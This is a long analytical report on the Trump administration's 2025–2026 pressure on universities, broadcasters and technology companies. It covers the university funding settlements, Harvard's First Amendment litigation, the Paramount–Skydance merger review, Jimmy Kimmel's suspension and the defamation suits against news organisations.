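Columbia made its first concessions on 21 March 2025, after officials had set several preconditions for discussing its federal funding. It signed a full three-year agreement on 23 July. The university denied breaking the law but promised to pay the government $200 million in three roughly equal instalments. It says the government chose that figure. It also put $21 million into a fund for employees with claims of antisemitic discrimination or harassment. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) calls this the largest settlement ever for victims of antisemitism.

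In return, the government closed its pending investigations, agreed to restore most of the cancelled health-research grants and promised to treat Columbia's future applications like anyone else's. More than half of the cancelled grants were restored within a week. But Columbia did not recover grants that agencies had cut at every university, such as some in climate research and public health.

An independent monitor checks whether Columbia keeps its promises. Columbia must give him data on admissions and on faculty hiring and promotion, along with any related documents he reasonably needs. Anyone at the university can report a suspected breach to him. The government can also request access to staff and records, including disciplinary records of foreign students. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What the Columbia Settlement Really Means*, written by free-speech lawyers based at Columbia,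 describes this as a regime of surveillance that will deter professors and students from speaking. The university replies that the admissions data is anonymous, that the government could already have demanded it, and that a monitor chosen by both sides is better than supervision by a judge or the Justice Department.

Bart Schwartz, the first monitor, served for about six months. In January 2026 Columbia University and the federal government replaced him with Charles Cooper, a Washington lawyer who had served in Ronald Reagan's Justice Department. The university's *Update on Columbia’s Resolution Agreement with the Federal Government* (2026) attributes the change to "administrative and logistical reasons".

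Columbia's leaders point above all to a clause under which the agreement gives the government no authority to dictate hiring, admissions or academic speech. But in the same document, Columbia agreed to appoint new professors jointly in its Institute for Israel and Jewish Studies and in economics, political science or public policy. A senior administrator must also review its regional programmes, starting with the Middle East, to ensure they are "comprehensive and balanced". The Knight Institute's lawyers know of no earlier case in which the federal government made a private university hire in particular fields. Columbia also agreed to ban protests inside academic buildings, take students off its disciplinary panels and become less financially dependent on foreign students.

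Poliakoff (2025), who leads a group of university trustees and alumni that has long wanted such reforms, argues that many people inside Columbia supported these changes and that the university is still independent. Columbia says it had already started on the measures against antisemitism. That may well be true, but the Knight Institute points out that even if Columbia wanted every one of these changes, it has given up the right to reverse them for three years. The clause on academic freedom would probably help the university in a dispute over a vague term, such as the ban on "proxies" for race in admissions, but it can't do much about an explicit promise to hire.

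### The other agreements

The University of Pennsylvania had settled three weeks before Columbia, and four more universities settled by the end of November 2025.

| University | Date in 2025 | Payment | Main policy terms | Research money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania (Penn) | 30 June | None | No transgender women in women's sport; women's records and trophies restored | About $175 million released |
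| Brown | 30 July | $50 million over ten years to local workforce groups | No stand-ins for race in admissions, including personal statements | Frozen funding restored, reportedly about $510 million |
| Virginia | 22 October | None | Follows Justice Department guidance against DEI programmes; reports to the department | No general freeze to lift; keeps its eligibility |
| Cornell | 7 November | $30 million to the government and $30 million for agricultural research | Uses the same guidance in staff training; president certifies compliance every quarter until the end of 2028 | More than $250 million restored |
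| Northwestern | 28 November | $75 million to the government over three years | Fixed protest and harassment rules; no gender-transition treatment for minors; admissions data | Hundreds of millions of dollars restored |

Together with Columbia, these universities promised to pay about $406 million, of which $305 million goes to the government. Ted Mitchell, who leads the American Council on Education, called Brown's arrangement "a step forward" from paying the government directly, but he doubted that Brown was safe from further pressure because "these are deals", not policies (Michigan Public's *Brown University strikes agreement with White House to restore lost federal funding* (2025)). Under Brown's $50 million agreement, the government closed its three investigations of the university without finding wrongdoing (JURIST's *Brown University reaches settlement deal with Trump*).

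The administration put pressure on the University of Virginia without a general freeze on its funding. The Justice Department opened seven investigations there in nine weeks, many of them about whether the university had obeyed Trump's order against diversity programmes. The university's president, Jim Ryan, resigned, saying that the government had threatened to gut its funding if he stayed (WBHM's *Trump has sued universities for billions. Here’s what the strategy tells us*). The university received more than $400 million in federal research money in the 2024 financial year.

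Northwestern got gentler terms than Columbia in some respects. A committee of its own trustees, rather than an outside monitor, oversees the agreement, and it only has to examine whether to rely less on foreign students, whereas Columbia has to take steps to do so. But for three years Northwestern may not change its policies on protest or harassment without the consent of the head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. Its president and the chair of its trustees must each certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The university also cancelled a 2024 agreement with student protesters. The full text published by Northwestern University contains all these terms, along with a clause denying the government any authority over the university's curriculum or research.

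Northwestern got one protection that the law firms lack. If the government thinks the university has broken the agreement, it must give notice, allow time to fix the problem and go through non-binding arbitration, which can last 60 days. It may not suspend grants during this process. But this protection covers only disputes about the agreement. The government gave up claims about past conduct and kept the right to investigate later conduct. Columbia's agreement has the same limit, and Columbia says US law does not allow a release for future conduct.

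### New demands, and the October 2025 compact

The government has since made new demands on universities that signed, though mostly outside the agreements. In November 2025 the EEOC sued Penn for information about Jewish employees, as part of an antisemitism investigation that began before Penn's agreement. That agreement covered only sex discrimination, so it did not protect Penn from the suit. In November 2026 the education and state departments wrote to universities in general, urging "heightened vigilance" against foreign exploitation of federally funded research. Columbia is reviewing that letter, according to *Columbia reviews federal call to ‘safeguard’ research from ‘foreign interference’* (Zuloaga, 2026). There appears to be no public case of the government formally accusing a university of breaking its agreement.

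On 1 October 2025, the administration made its broadest new demand, a "Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education" sent to nine universities. They included Penn and Brown, which had settled that summer. Universities that signed would get preference for federal funds. In return, they would have to freeze tuition for five years, limit foreign students to 15% of undergraduates, require standardised admissions tests, and ignore race and sex in admissions and hiring. They would also have to stay out of political debates as institutions and change or abolish departments that punished or belittled conservative ideas.

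It was not clear whether universities that rejected the compact would only miss out on extra money or would also lose the federal benefits they already had. Officials presented the compact as a route to extra money, but they also wrote that universities were free to choose other values if they gave up "federal benefits". A university could hardly run a medical school without any federal benefits, and a threat to withdraw them would be much more open to challenge as an unconstitutional condition.

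The Massachusetts Institute of Technology was the first university to refuse the compact. Its president, Sally Kornbluth, wrote that the government should fund science on scientific merit alone. Brown, Penn, the University of Southern California, Virginia, Dartmouth and Arizona then declined. Vanderbilt and the University of Texas at Austin did not refuse outright, but neither signed by the government's November deadline. Virginia rejected the compact on 17 October and signed its own agreement with the Justice Department five days later, so a university could reject a general policy and still settle when investigators had singled it out. Universities continued to settle in 2026. North Carolina's agreement in October resolved investigations of antisemitism and racial discrimination, according to *Trump Administration Forces University Settlement Over Disgusting Campus Antisemitism* (Charles,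 2026).

### Harvard's refusal

In late March 2025 the administration began reviewing about $9 billion in grants and contracts for Harvard and its affiliated hospitals. On 11 April it sent the university a list of demands. Many concerned conduct that civil-rights law already covers, such as racial preferences, discipline and the handling of complaints. Others concerned central university functions. The administration told Harvard to reduce the power of students and untenured faculty in its governance, have an outsider audit its departments for "viewpoint diversity", and recruit professors and students to any department that fell short.

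Harvard's president, Alan Garber, rejected the government's demands on 14 April, and within hours the government froze $2.2 billion in grants. Harvard sued a week later. In May the education secretary told the university that it would get no new grants, and agencies sent letters ending existing ones. The government also tried to stop Harvard from enrolling foreign students, first by withdrawing its certification to host them and then by presidential proclamation. Judge Allison Burroughs blocked both attempts.

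Harvard and the administration kept negotiating. In the summer of 2025 they were reportedly close to a settlement under which Harvard would pay $500 million, according to Ocean State Media's *Exactly what is in the Ivy League deals with the Trump administration*, but they did not reach one. Stoll (2026) writes in *Harvard Has No Entitlement to Federal Billions, Federal Lawyer Tells Appeals Court* that Harvard has meanwhile made some limited changes of the kind the government wanted.

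Burroughs ruled for Harvard on 3 September 2025. She found that the government had cut the funding in retaliation for the university's refusal, in violation of the First Amendment, and had ignored the procedure in Title VI. *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (Casey and Thanawala, 2026) reports that the ruling restored more than $2.6 billion. The government paid while it appealed.

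The government continued its campaign against Harvard after the ruling. In 2026 the Justice Department sued to obtain Harvard's admissions data, and in March it filed another suit, alleging that the university had shown "deliberate indifference" to antisemitism. A different judge dismissed the antisemitism suit in August, and the government has appealed (The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026)). In July the government also opened an investigation into Harvard's financial aid for Chinese students, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Files Brief in Federal Funding Case* (2026). An injunction covers only the measures a judge has reviewed, so the government could still put pressure on Harvard through its many other dealings with the university.

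### The administration's case on antisemitism and admissions

The Justice Department argues that Harvard's lawyers begin their account of the dispute too late. Its *Appellants' Reply Brief*, filed in August 2026, goes back to 2023, when the Supreme Court held that Harvard's admissions system discriminated by race. The lower courts in that case had found that the system reduced the number of Asian Americans admitted by 11.1%. The brief also covers the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 and the protests that followed. It describes swastikas near Harvard's Jewish student centre, an assault, the occupation of university buildings, and calls for violence against Jews on campus chat platforms. The department also points out that Harvard's own task force documented serious antisemitism and recommended reforms to admissions, discipline and governance, which are among the areas the government's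 demands cover.

The record is substantial, and Burroughs accepted much of it. She wrote that antisemitism had "plagued" Harvard in recent years and that the university was "wrong to tolerate hateful behavior for as long as it did". The administration makes similar claims about other universities. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Cornell, for instance, mentions scholarships based on racial identity and the alleged use of diversity criteria in hiring professors.

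Burroughs found that the research that lost funding had little connection to discrimination against Jews, and concluded that the government had used antisemitism as a "smokescreen" for an ideological attack. Ending a cancer research grant does not directly help a Jewish student harassed by protesters, and a Jewish scientist may well lose a laboratory because of it. The government could reply that only a financial penalty gets a rich university's attention. That is probably true, but the force of the penalty is also the reason to hold a hearing before imposing it.

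The department mainly answers the retaliation claim by arguing that the government would have cut the money anyway, a defence from *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977). It says most of the April demands concerned conduct, and that Harvard rejected all of them instead of accepting the lawful ones and objecting to the rest.

The timing counts against the claim that officials had already decided to cut Harvard's money because of past discrimination. The government froze the grants on the day Harvard refused its demands, but the health department did not issue a formal finding against the university until 30 June, eleven weeks later, the same gap as at Columbia. If the decision had already been made, it is hard to see why officials waited for Harvard's answer. The department could say that they were giving Harvard a last chance to reform, as Title VI encourages. But then they would have had to separate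 the reforms that the law required from demands about what professors think.

The department also denies that it had to follow Title VI's procedure. Its lawyers say that agencies ended the grants under an ordinary contract term that lets them stop funding work that no longer serves their priorities. They argue that Congress did not make Title VI the only way to fight discrimination, and that Harvard's reading would give discriminators more procedural rights than any other grantee. This is a fair point about the statute's text, but if an agency can avoid a Title VI hearing by citing the contract, it has little reason to hold one.

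### The claims-court argument

Three judges of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the case on 5 October 2026. The government's lawyer, Michael Velchik, said little about antisemitism and argued mainly about which court should decide the case. In Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026), a former Justice Department lawyer who supports Harvard says this was the first time the government had made jurisdiction its main argument.

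The Tucker Act of 1887 sends most contract claims against the United States to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, which can award money but generally cannot issue an injunction. The government argues that a research grant is a contract, and that Burroughs in effect ordered the government to perform it when she voided the letters that ended the grants and forbade agencies to withhold payment. In its view, only the claims court can hear such a dispute, and the remedy is damages.

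Recent rulings give the government considerable support. In *NIH v. American Public Health Association*, decided thirteen days before Burroughs ruled, the Supreme Court held that a district judge probably could not order the NIH to keep paying cancelled grants. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who cast the deciding vote, wrote that a district court can review an agency's general policy, but that challenges to the termination of individual grants belong in the claims court, even when the policy led to the termination. Velchik therefore accepts that Burroughs could rule on the April freeze orders and objects only to her ruling on the termination letters. On 7 August 2026, the First Circuit itself threw out part of another judge's order because that part told agencies to resume grant payments.

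Paul Clement, who represents Harvard and also argued for the law firms, told the judges that Harvard wanted protection against future retaliation, not a refund, and that its claims did not depend on the terms of any contract. He described the terminations as part of a campaign in which officials looked for every connection between the government and Harvard and cut it. A court that treated each letter as a separate contract dispute would miss that campaign.

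If the government wins, Harvard could keep a judgment that the freeze was unconstitutional and still have no court order protecting its grants. It would have to sue again in the claims court and show that agencies broke the terms of each grant. The First Amendment does not entitle anyone to a payment, so that court does not hear claims that rest on it alone. An official's motive, which decides a retaliation case, might matter little there. Velchik told the judges that the grant terms allow termination "for any policy reason", even over a university's use of lead paint. On that reading, a university could prove that an agency punished it for its speech and still lose, because the agency did not break the contract.

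Even a university that won in court might not receive damages until years after its laboratories had dismissed staff and abandoned experiments. In the meantime, the government could offer to restore the funding in return for a settlement. Without an injunction, a university with a strong constitutional claim would bargain from much the same position as one with a weak claim.

The judges seemed unconvinced by the government. Judge Sandra Lynch said there had been no investigation or findings, and that the administration apparently "didn't want to have to cope with" the law and facts of the case. But the precedents are less favourable to Harvard than the hearing was. In two recent rulings, the First Circuit refused to let district judges order payments on grants. The court does not appear to have ruled in Harvard's case as of early December 2026. Since Harvard has received the money, a loss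 could start a new dispute over whether it has to pay any of it back.

The same judges heard the case on foreign students the next day. They asked whether they still needed to rule on Trump's proclamation, which had expired more than ten months earlier, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Questions Need To Rule On Expired Harvard Visa Ban*.

### The University of California rulings

Researchers and staff at the University of California sued over lost federal funding, though the university itself did not. In June 2025 a group led by Neeta Thakur, a lung specialist in San Francisco, challenged the cancellation of their grants. Judge Rita Lin ordered several agencies to restore the money, and her later orders covered most of the $584 million that the government had suspended at the university's Los Angeles campus (UCLA) over alleged antisemitism.

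The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled differently on different claims in the case. In August 2025 it refused to pause Lin's first order, finding that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by ending grants because of their connection to diversity. In 2026 it applied the Supreme Court's NIH ruling to other claims and rejected the researchers' argument that they were exempt because they had no contract with the government. This puts the researchers in an odd position, since people without a contract usually have no grounds to sue in the claims court. The Ninth Circuit also decided the First Amendment claim, but the Justice Department points out that nobody had asked the court whether the Tucker Act applied to that claim. Harvard's chapter of the American Association of University Professors cites the decision to support its own case against the funding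 cuts.

Faculty and staff unions brought a different case after the government demanded about $1.2 billion from UCLA to settle. On 14 November 2025 Lin barred the administration from fining the university or cutting its funding over alleged discrimination without following the procedure in Title VI. She described a "playbook" in which officials announced investigations to justify cutting off funding, then used the loss to force ideological changes. The unions could show harm because their members had changed what they taught and researched out of fear. They also asked for protection against future cuts instead of payment on cancelled grants, which makes it harder for the government to call their case a contract dispute.

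## Media companies: the president's lawsuits and the regulator's approval

The federal government has power over some media companies because they own television stations that need federal licences, want to merge, or are fighting antitrust cases. A funding freeze like the one at Harvard would hardly affect media companies, which get little federal money. Trump was already suing several of them as a private citizen when he won the 2024 election, and from January 2025 he also controlled the agencies that handle licences, mergers and antitrust cases. Between December 2024 and September 2025, five companies paid about $91.5 million to settle with him. The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and the BBC fought him in court instead, with mixed results.

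### Five settlements

A company normally fights a weak lawsuit, because paying one plaintiff attracts others, but a pending merger can make settling cheaper. Paramount, which owns the CBS television network, paid Trump's side $16 million while it waited for approval of an $8 billion merger. If losing the merger would have cost shareholders $800 million, a tenth of its value, then raising the odds of approval by two percentage points was worth $16 million. The company's lawyers could make this calculation without anyone in government mentioning the merger.

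| Company and date | Trump's claim | Strength of the claim | Payment | Federal business at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, owned by Disney (December 2024) | An anchor defamed him by saying a jury had found him liable for rape | Fair; a judge had refused to dismiss it | $15 million to a future presidential foundation and museum, $1 million for legal fees | Station licences, but no large merger |
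| Meta (January 2025) | Facebook and Instagram broke the law by suspending him after the Capitol riot of January 2021 | Very weak | $25 million, of which $22 million goes to his presidential library | An FTC case that could have forced it to sell Instagram and WhatsApp |
| X, formerly Twitter (February 2025) | Much the same as against Meta | Very weak; a judge had dismissed it in 2022 | Reportedly about $10 million | An SEC lawsuit against its owner, Elon Musk, whose other companies hold federal contracts |
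| Paramount (July 2025) | CBS deceived the public by editing an interview | Very weak | $16 million for his presidential library and legal fees | FCC approval of its merger with Skydance |
| YouTube, owned by Google (September 2025) | Much the same as against Meta | Very weak | $22 million towards a White House ballroom, $2.5 million to other plaintiffs | Two Justice Department antitrust cases |

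ABC faced the greatest risk at trial. In 2023 a New York jury had found Trump liable for sexually abusing the writer E. Jean Carroll, but not for rape as state law then defined it. The ABC anchor George Stephanopoulos said repeatedly on air that Trump had been found liable for rape. ABC had a reasonable defense, because the judge in Carroll's case had written that the jury's finding amounted to rape in the ordinary sense of the word. But it settled before Trump took office, a day after a court ordered both Stephanopoulos and Trump to testify under oath, and published a note of regret.

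The claims against the social media companies were much weaker, because the First Amendment restricts governments and doesn't stop a private company from closing someone's account. To get around this, Trump argued that Democratic politicians had pressured the platforms into banning him, a coercion argument like the NRA's against New York's insurance regulator. A judge dismissed the Twitter case in May 2022 because Trump had not shown that the government was responsible for the ban. The companies were therefore in a strong legal position when they paid. X's payment is the hardest to read as a response to pressure, since Musk had spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump and was working in his administration at the time.

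### Paramount and the Skydance merger

In October 2024 CBS interviewed Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in the election, for *60 Minutes*. It broadcast one part of her answer to a question about Israel on that programme and a different part on another. Trump sued CBS for $10 billion, alleging that it had edited the interview to help the Democrats, and later raised his demand to $20 billion. He relied mainly on a Texas law that protects consumers from deceptive selling, and his lawyer said the editing had caused him "mental anguish", according to Fortune (2025). CBS replied that it had shortened a long answer, as broadcasters routinely do. CNN (2025) reported that most legal experts thought the suit "frivolous and dangerous".

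In October 2024 the Center for American Rights, a conservative law firm, complained to the FCC that CBS had distorted the news in the same interview, and asked the commission to make the network release the full transcript. In December the firm also asked the FCC to attach conditions to Paramount's merger with Skydance, a film company run by David Ellison. The companies answered on 2 January 2025 that any condition about viewpoints would override CBS's editorial judgement and amount to an attack on the First Amendment. They added that complaints about employment discrimination were outside the FCC's remit. The law firm then suggested, among other measures, an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias and more ideological variety in hiring. The FCC's order approving the merger, *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025), describes this exchange.

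Trump made Brendan Carr chairman of the FCC in January 2025. Carr revived the complaint about the interview days after his Democratic predecessor had dismissed it. CBS then gave the commission the transcript and the video. The merger review continued through the spring.

Late on 1 July, Paramount announced its settlement with Trump, which a mediator had helped them reach. The $16 million covers the plaintiffs' legal costs and a contribution to Trump's future library, and *60 Minutes* must publish transcripts of its interviews with presidential candidates, according to CBS News' *Paramount, President Trump reach $16 million settlement over "60 Minutes" lawsuit*. Paramount did not apologise.

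Ellison met Carr in person that month to argue for the merger, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). On 22 July Skydance's general counsel promised Carr in a letter that the new company would have no DEI programmes and that its news and entertainment would reflect a range of political views. The letter also promised that CBS's reporting would be "fair, unbiased, and fact-based" and that an ombudsman would examine complaints of bias for at least two years. Skydance and Paramount had resisted much of this in January. The FCC approved the merger 2–1 on 24 July, and the companies set 7 August as the closing date.

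### Did the payment buy the approval?

Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, voted against the merger. She wrote in her *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that the commission had used its power to pressure Paramount into "a private legal settlement". As a commissioner, she was well placed to know whether this happened, but her one-page dissent identifies no conversation in which an official asked for the payment.

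The timing supports her. The FCC aims to decide on a merger within 180 days, but this one took 321, or 251 counting from 15 November 2024, when it opened a second round of comments because the companies had changed their application. Yet the case was fairly simple, because Skydance owned no television stations and so the merger left no local market with fewer competitors. The FCC approved the merger 23 days after the settlement. On the day Skydance sent its letters, Trump wrote on social media that he expected another $20 million from Paramount's new owners in advertising and similar programming. Paramount said it knew of no such promise.

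The FCC's order describes Trump's lawsuit as unrelated to the merger review. Paramount also said the settlement had nothing to do with the merger, and Carr denied any connection. Paramount may have had other reasons to settle. The case was before a Texas judge whom Trump had appointed and who had not yet ruled on CBS's request to dismiss it, and a company can reasonably pay to avoid years of litigation. The merger raised few ordinary objections, so the FCC might well have approved it without the settlement.

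Paramount probably paid with the merger in mind, since it would otherwise struggle to justify the settlement to shareholders. It is much less clear that an official demanded the money. This matters legally because a court can attribute little to the government when a company volunteers a payment out of fear. In May 2025 three senators had warned Paramount that paying for regulatory favour could break the federal bribery law, which gave everyone involved a strong reason to keep the settlement and the merger separate in written records.

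Skydance's promises about news coverage are better documented. The FCC's order approving the deal says in a footnote that the approval is "not conditional", but its conclusion makes the approval "subject to the commitments contained herein". The order also calls Skydance's promise on diversity programmes "firm and definite". In the same order, the FCC rejected labour unions' request for a condition on how much union-made programming the company would produce, saying that the First Amendment and the commission's statute forbid one. Skydance's promise to broadcast a wider range of political opinions raises at least as serious a problem. The FCC's implicit answer is that Skydance volunteered its promise, whereas the unions wanted the commission to impose theirs.

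That distinction is unconvincing because Skydance was not free to say nothing. Its general counsel wrote the letters while the FCC was deciding whether to allow the purchase and the complaint about CBS's coverage was still pending. The ruling in the NRA's case suggests that such a bargain can be as unlawful as a threat, but someone would have to bring the claim, and Skydance had no reason to after its merger was approved.

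Carr has a serious argument for the FCC's interest in the subject. Broadcasters use public airwaves under licences that oblige them to serve the public interest, and he believes audiences have good reason to distrust the national networks. He welcomed Skydance's commitment to "make significant changes" at CBS, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Paramount, Skydance Win Merger Approval, Set Aug. 7 Closing Date* (2025). The order also cites a precedent, the 2011 merger of Comcast and NBC Universal, in which the companies agreed to keep an ombudsman. Public Knowledge's *FCC Formally Approves Paramount Global/Skydance Media Merger* nevertheless calls the new conditions unprecedented. NBC's ombudsman was meant to protect journalists from interference by the company's owners, while CBS's considers outsiders' complaints about the journalists and reports to the company's president.

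In the autumn of 2025 Ellison made Bari Weiss, a prominent critic of liberal bias in the press, the editor-in-chief of CBS News. An owner is entitled to change a newsroom's politics, and Ellison may have wanted to do so without any encouragement. It is also unclear why CBS decided to end Stephen Colbert's late-night show. The network announced the decision on 17 July, three days after Colbert called the settlement a "big fat bribe" on air and a week before the FCC's vote. CBS said the reasons were purely financial, and the show was reportedly losing about $40 million a year.

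### Jimmy Kimmel's suspension

The administration pressured ABC more openly in September 2025. On 15 September the network's late-night host, Jimmy Kimmel, said that Trump's supporters were desperately trying to portray the man accused of murdering Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, as "anything other than one of them". The next day prosecutors published evidence that the suspect had moved to the left, so Kimmel was probably wrong to imply that he was a Trump supporter.

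Two days after the monologue, Carr told a podcast host that broadcasters could deal with Kimmel "the easy way or the hard way", and encouraged local stations to stop carrying the show. Most stations that broadcast ABC's programmes belong to other companies. One of them, Nexstar, announced within hours that its stations would drop Kimmel, and ABC then suspended the show indefinitely. Sinclair, another large owner, also dropped the show. Nexstar needed the FCC to approve its $6.2 billion purchase of a rival, Tegna, and to waive or change the rule that no company may own stations reaching more than 39% of the country's households. Nexstar said it had decided to drop Kimmel without consulting the FCC.

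Carr later said that he had threatened nobody's licence and that Kimmel's troubles were due to ratings. That is hard to accept, because the companies dropped the show on the day Carr spoke, rather than the day after the monologue, and he was the official who would decide on Nexstar's purchase.

ABC reversed itself within a week. Performers' unions protested, hundreds of actors and other entertainers signed an open letter, and customers publicly cancelled their subscriptions to Disney's streaming services. The research firm Antenna later estimated that the Disney+ cancellation rate roughly doubled that month to 8%, although a price rise that Disney announced in the same week may account for some of the increase. Republicans objected too, including Senator Ted Cruz, who disliked what Kimmel had said but compared Carr's remarks to a gangster's threat and warned that Democrats would one day use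 the same power against conservatives.

Kimmel returned on 23 September to an audience of more than 6 million, several times his usual number. Nexstar and Sinclair kept the show off their stations for three more days. Disney was unusual among the companies under pressure because its customers could punish it quickly and at little expense, an option that Paul Weiss's clients and Columbia's students did not have. Disney's customers were also objecting to a single, visible decision that the company could easily reverse.

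### The organisations that went to court

Trump sued The Wall Street Journal in July 2025 over an article about a birthday letter to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that bore Trump's name. He denied writing the letter and demanded $10 billion. As a public figure, Trump has to show that the newspaper knew its story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, a test called "actual malice". The Supreme Court created the test in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) so that officials could not bankrupt newspapers over honest mistakes.

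Judge Darrin Gayles dismissed Trump's suit against the Wall Street Journal over its Epstein reporting for the second time on 31 October 2026 and barred him from filing it again. Gayles noted that the reporters had investigated carefully and asked Trump for comment before publication. Trump's lawyers had argued that the newspaper should have dropped the story once he denied it. Gayles said this would conflict with the First Amendment, according to Reuters' *Judge ends Trump's attempts to sue Wall Street Journal over Epstein reporting* (2026). Such a requirement would let any politician stop an article by issuing a denial. Trump has appealed.

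The New York Times has done less well. Trump sued the paper and Penguin Random House for $15 billion in September 2025 over articles and a book about his finances. On 19 November 2026, Judge Steven Merryday removed 27 of the 34 disputed statements from the case but let Trump continue with the other seven, which concern accusations of tax fraud, money laundering and similar crimes (Claims Journal's *NYT Must Face Trump $15 Billion Defamation Suit, Judge Rules* (2026)). He reasoned that journalists who accuse someone of a complex financial crime need an explicit opinion from a qualified expert, and that these journalists knew this but did not get one.

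The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Judge gets First Amendment wrong in greenlighting Trump’s NYT lawsuit* argues that the ruling micromanages editorial decisions in a way that Supreme Court precedent forbids. That precedent is somewhat less one-sided, because failing to investigate is not enough to prove actual malice but deliberately avoiding the truth can be. Judge Merryday treated the missing expert opinion as deliberate avoidance. That seems a stretch, because reporters can sincerely believe their reading of tax records without paying an accountant to confirm it. His ruling decides only that Trump's allegations, if true, are enough for the case to continue, and the newspaper says it will keep defending itself.

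The BBC made the worst mistake of the three. In a documentary shown shortly before the 2024 election, it joined two separate parts of Trump's speech of 6 January 2021 so that he seemed to be directly urging violence. The BBC apologised, and its director-general and head of news resigned, but it refused to pay. Trump sued for $10 billion in December 2025. On 10 November 2026 Judge Jeffrey Kuntz, whom Trump had appointed earlier that year, dismissed a claim under Florida's law on unfair business practices and let the defamation claim proceed. He criticised *Sullivan*, saying it had no real basis in the Constitution's original meaning, but accepted that it bound him (CNN's *Trump’s $10B defamation lawsuit against BBC survives bid to dismiss it* (2026)).

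Trump still has to prove that the film damaged him, which may be difficult because he won the election. A different judge ordered him to testify under oath by 11 December, after the BBC's lawyers complained that he was delaying, according to the Associated Press's *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026). A plaintiff who claims billions for damage to his reputation has to let the other side examine that reputation, and a company that settles early gives up this advantage.

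Other disputes are about access. In February 2025 the White House began excluding Associated Press reporters because the news agency would not adopt "Gulf of America", Trump's name for the Gulf of Mexico. That April, a judge ordered the White House to restore the agency's access on First Amendment grounds (*AP wins reinstatement to White House events*, 2025). But in June an appeals panel suspended much of the order and let officials keep the agency out of the Oval Office and other small rooms during the appeal. The government argued that a president may choose whom he invites into his office, much as he chooses who interviews him.

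In September 2026 the White House went further and barred CNN, MS NOW and Politico from its grounds. A judge rejected its claims about national security and ordered it to readmit their journalists (Boggs and Thomas, *Judge orders Trump White House to restore CNN, MS Now, Politico access*, 2026). On 24 September officials were still turning the journalists away (Abdalla, *White House bars media outlets despite judge’s order to restore access*, 2026). On 13 October a judge ruled that Trump may not exclude news organisations because he dislikes their coverage, at least until a trial (Folkenflik, *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House*, 2026). Excluding a whole organisation from the grounds is much harder to defend as a choice of guests than keeping one agency out of the Oval Office.

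Most of the organisations that fought also had less to lose from regulators. Neither The New York Times nor the BBC owns American television stations or had a large merger under federal review. The Wall Street Journal is a partial exception, because the Murdoch family that controls its parent company also controls Fox, which owns many stations. It would therefore be unfair to attribute the difference between newspapers and television networks simply to courage. The newspapers' cases still show that a defendant can get a weak claim dismissed even when the plaintiff is the president, and CBS gave up its chance to try.

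### What happened to the companies that settled

ABC's settlement ended one lawsuit but did not end the administration's pressure on the company. In March 2025, three months after the settlement, Carr opened an investigation into diversity programmes at Disney and ABC. When Kimmel returned to the air that September, Trump threatened ABC again, recalling that the network had given him $16 million the last time and writing, "This one sounds even more lucrative." In November 2025 he called for ABC to lose its licences after one of its reporters asked Saudi Arabia's crown prince about the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

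The FCC took a more concrete step in April 2026, when it ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for licence renewal years early. It linked the order to its investigation of diversity programmes. Days earlier, Trump had demanded Kimmel's dismissal over a joke about the first lady. The FCC very rarely revokes a licence, and doing so requires a long hearing, but an owner whose licences are under review will find it harder to sell stations or plan ahead.

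The FTC took Meta to trial in April 2025 despite the company's payment, and Meta kept Instagram and WhatsApp because a judge ruled in its favour that November. The Justice Department also kept trying to break up Google's advertising business after YouTube settled. Both cases had begun years earlier, and dropping them would have been awkward for an administration that also wanted to look tough on large technology companies.

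Paramount is the only one of the five that got a clear regulatory decision in its favour soon after paying. But when the FCC approved the merger, it left the complaint about the Harris interview open and said the approval would not limit what it might do about it. Trump kept attacking *60 Minutes* under its new owners. In February 2026 Paramount agreed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN, for about $110 billion including debt, so it had to ask the administration to clear a merger many times larger than the first. Nexstar, the first to drop Kimmel, got FCC approval in March to buy Tegna.

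## Large technology companies: gifts, tariff relief and payments to the state

Unlike Paramount, which paid Trump to settle a lawsuit, the largest technology companies mostly had no formal dispute with him, apart from the personal lawsuits that Meta, X and YouTube settled. In 2025 they gave money, changed policies and promised investment while he was making decisions about tariffs, export licences and antitrust cases that were worth far more to them than the gifts.

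When a company seeks favour in this way, neither side usually states the terms. Suppose a firm gives $1 million to a project the president likes, and two months later he exempts its product from a tariff. He may have done so because of the gift, or because the tariff would have raised prices for voters. To prove bribery, prosecutors, who work for him, would have to show that he took the money in return for the exemption. The firm has no reason to sue over a favour, and a competitor that suspects a bargain would struggle to prove one. Even when a bargain is public, as with the chipmakers Intel and Nvidia, outsiders may learn little about the negotiations. Important details of those two bargains emerged only in 2026, after an Intel shareholder sued and Nvidia's chief executive answered questions under oath in a congressional inquiry.

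### Donations and gestures

Trump's 2025 inaugural committee raised about $239 million, more than twice the record he had set in 2017. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia gave $1 million each, and Tim Cook of Apple and Sam Altman of OpenAI each gave the same amount personally. Companies often donate to inaugurations. Microsoft had given $500,000 each to Trump's first inauguration and Joe Biden's, but Meta had given to neither. $1 million is a small sum for companies of this size. In early 2026 Nvidia was making that much in operating profit about every two and a half minutes.

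On 7 January 2025, two weeks before the inauguration, Meta announced that it would replace its American fact-checkers with notes written by users and loosen its rules on posts about immigration and gender. Three days later it told staff it was ending its diversity programmes. The previous year, Trump had threatened to imprison Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, if he interfered in the election. When a reporter asked whether the new policies were a response to such threats, Trump said "probably".

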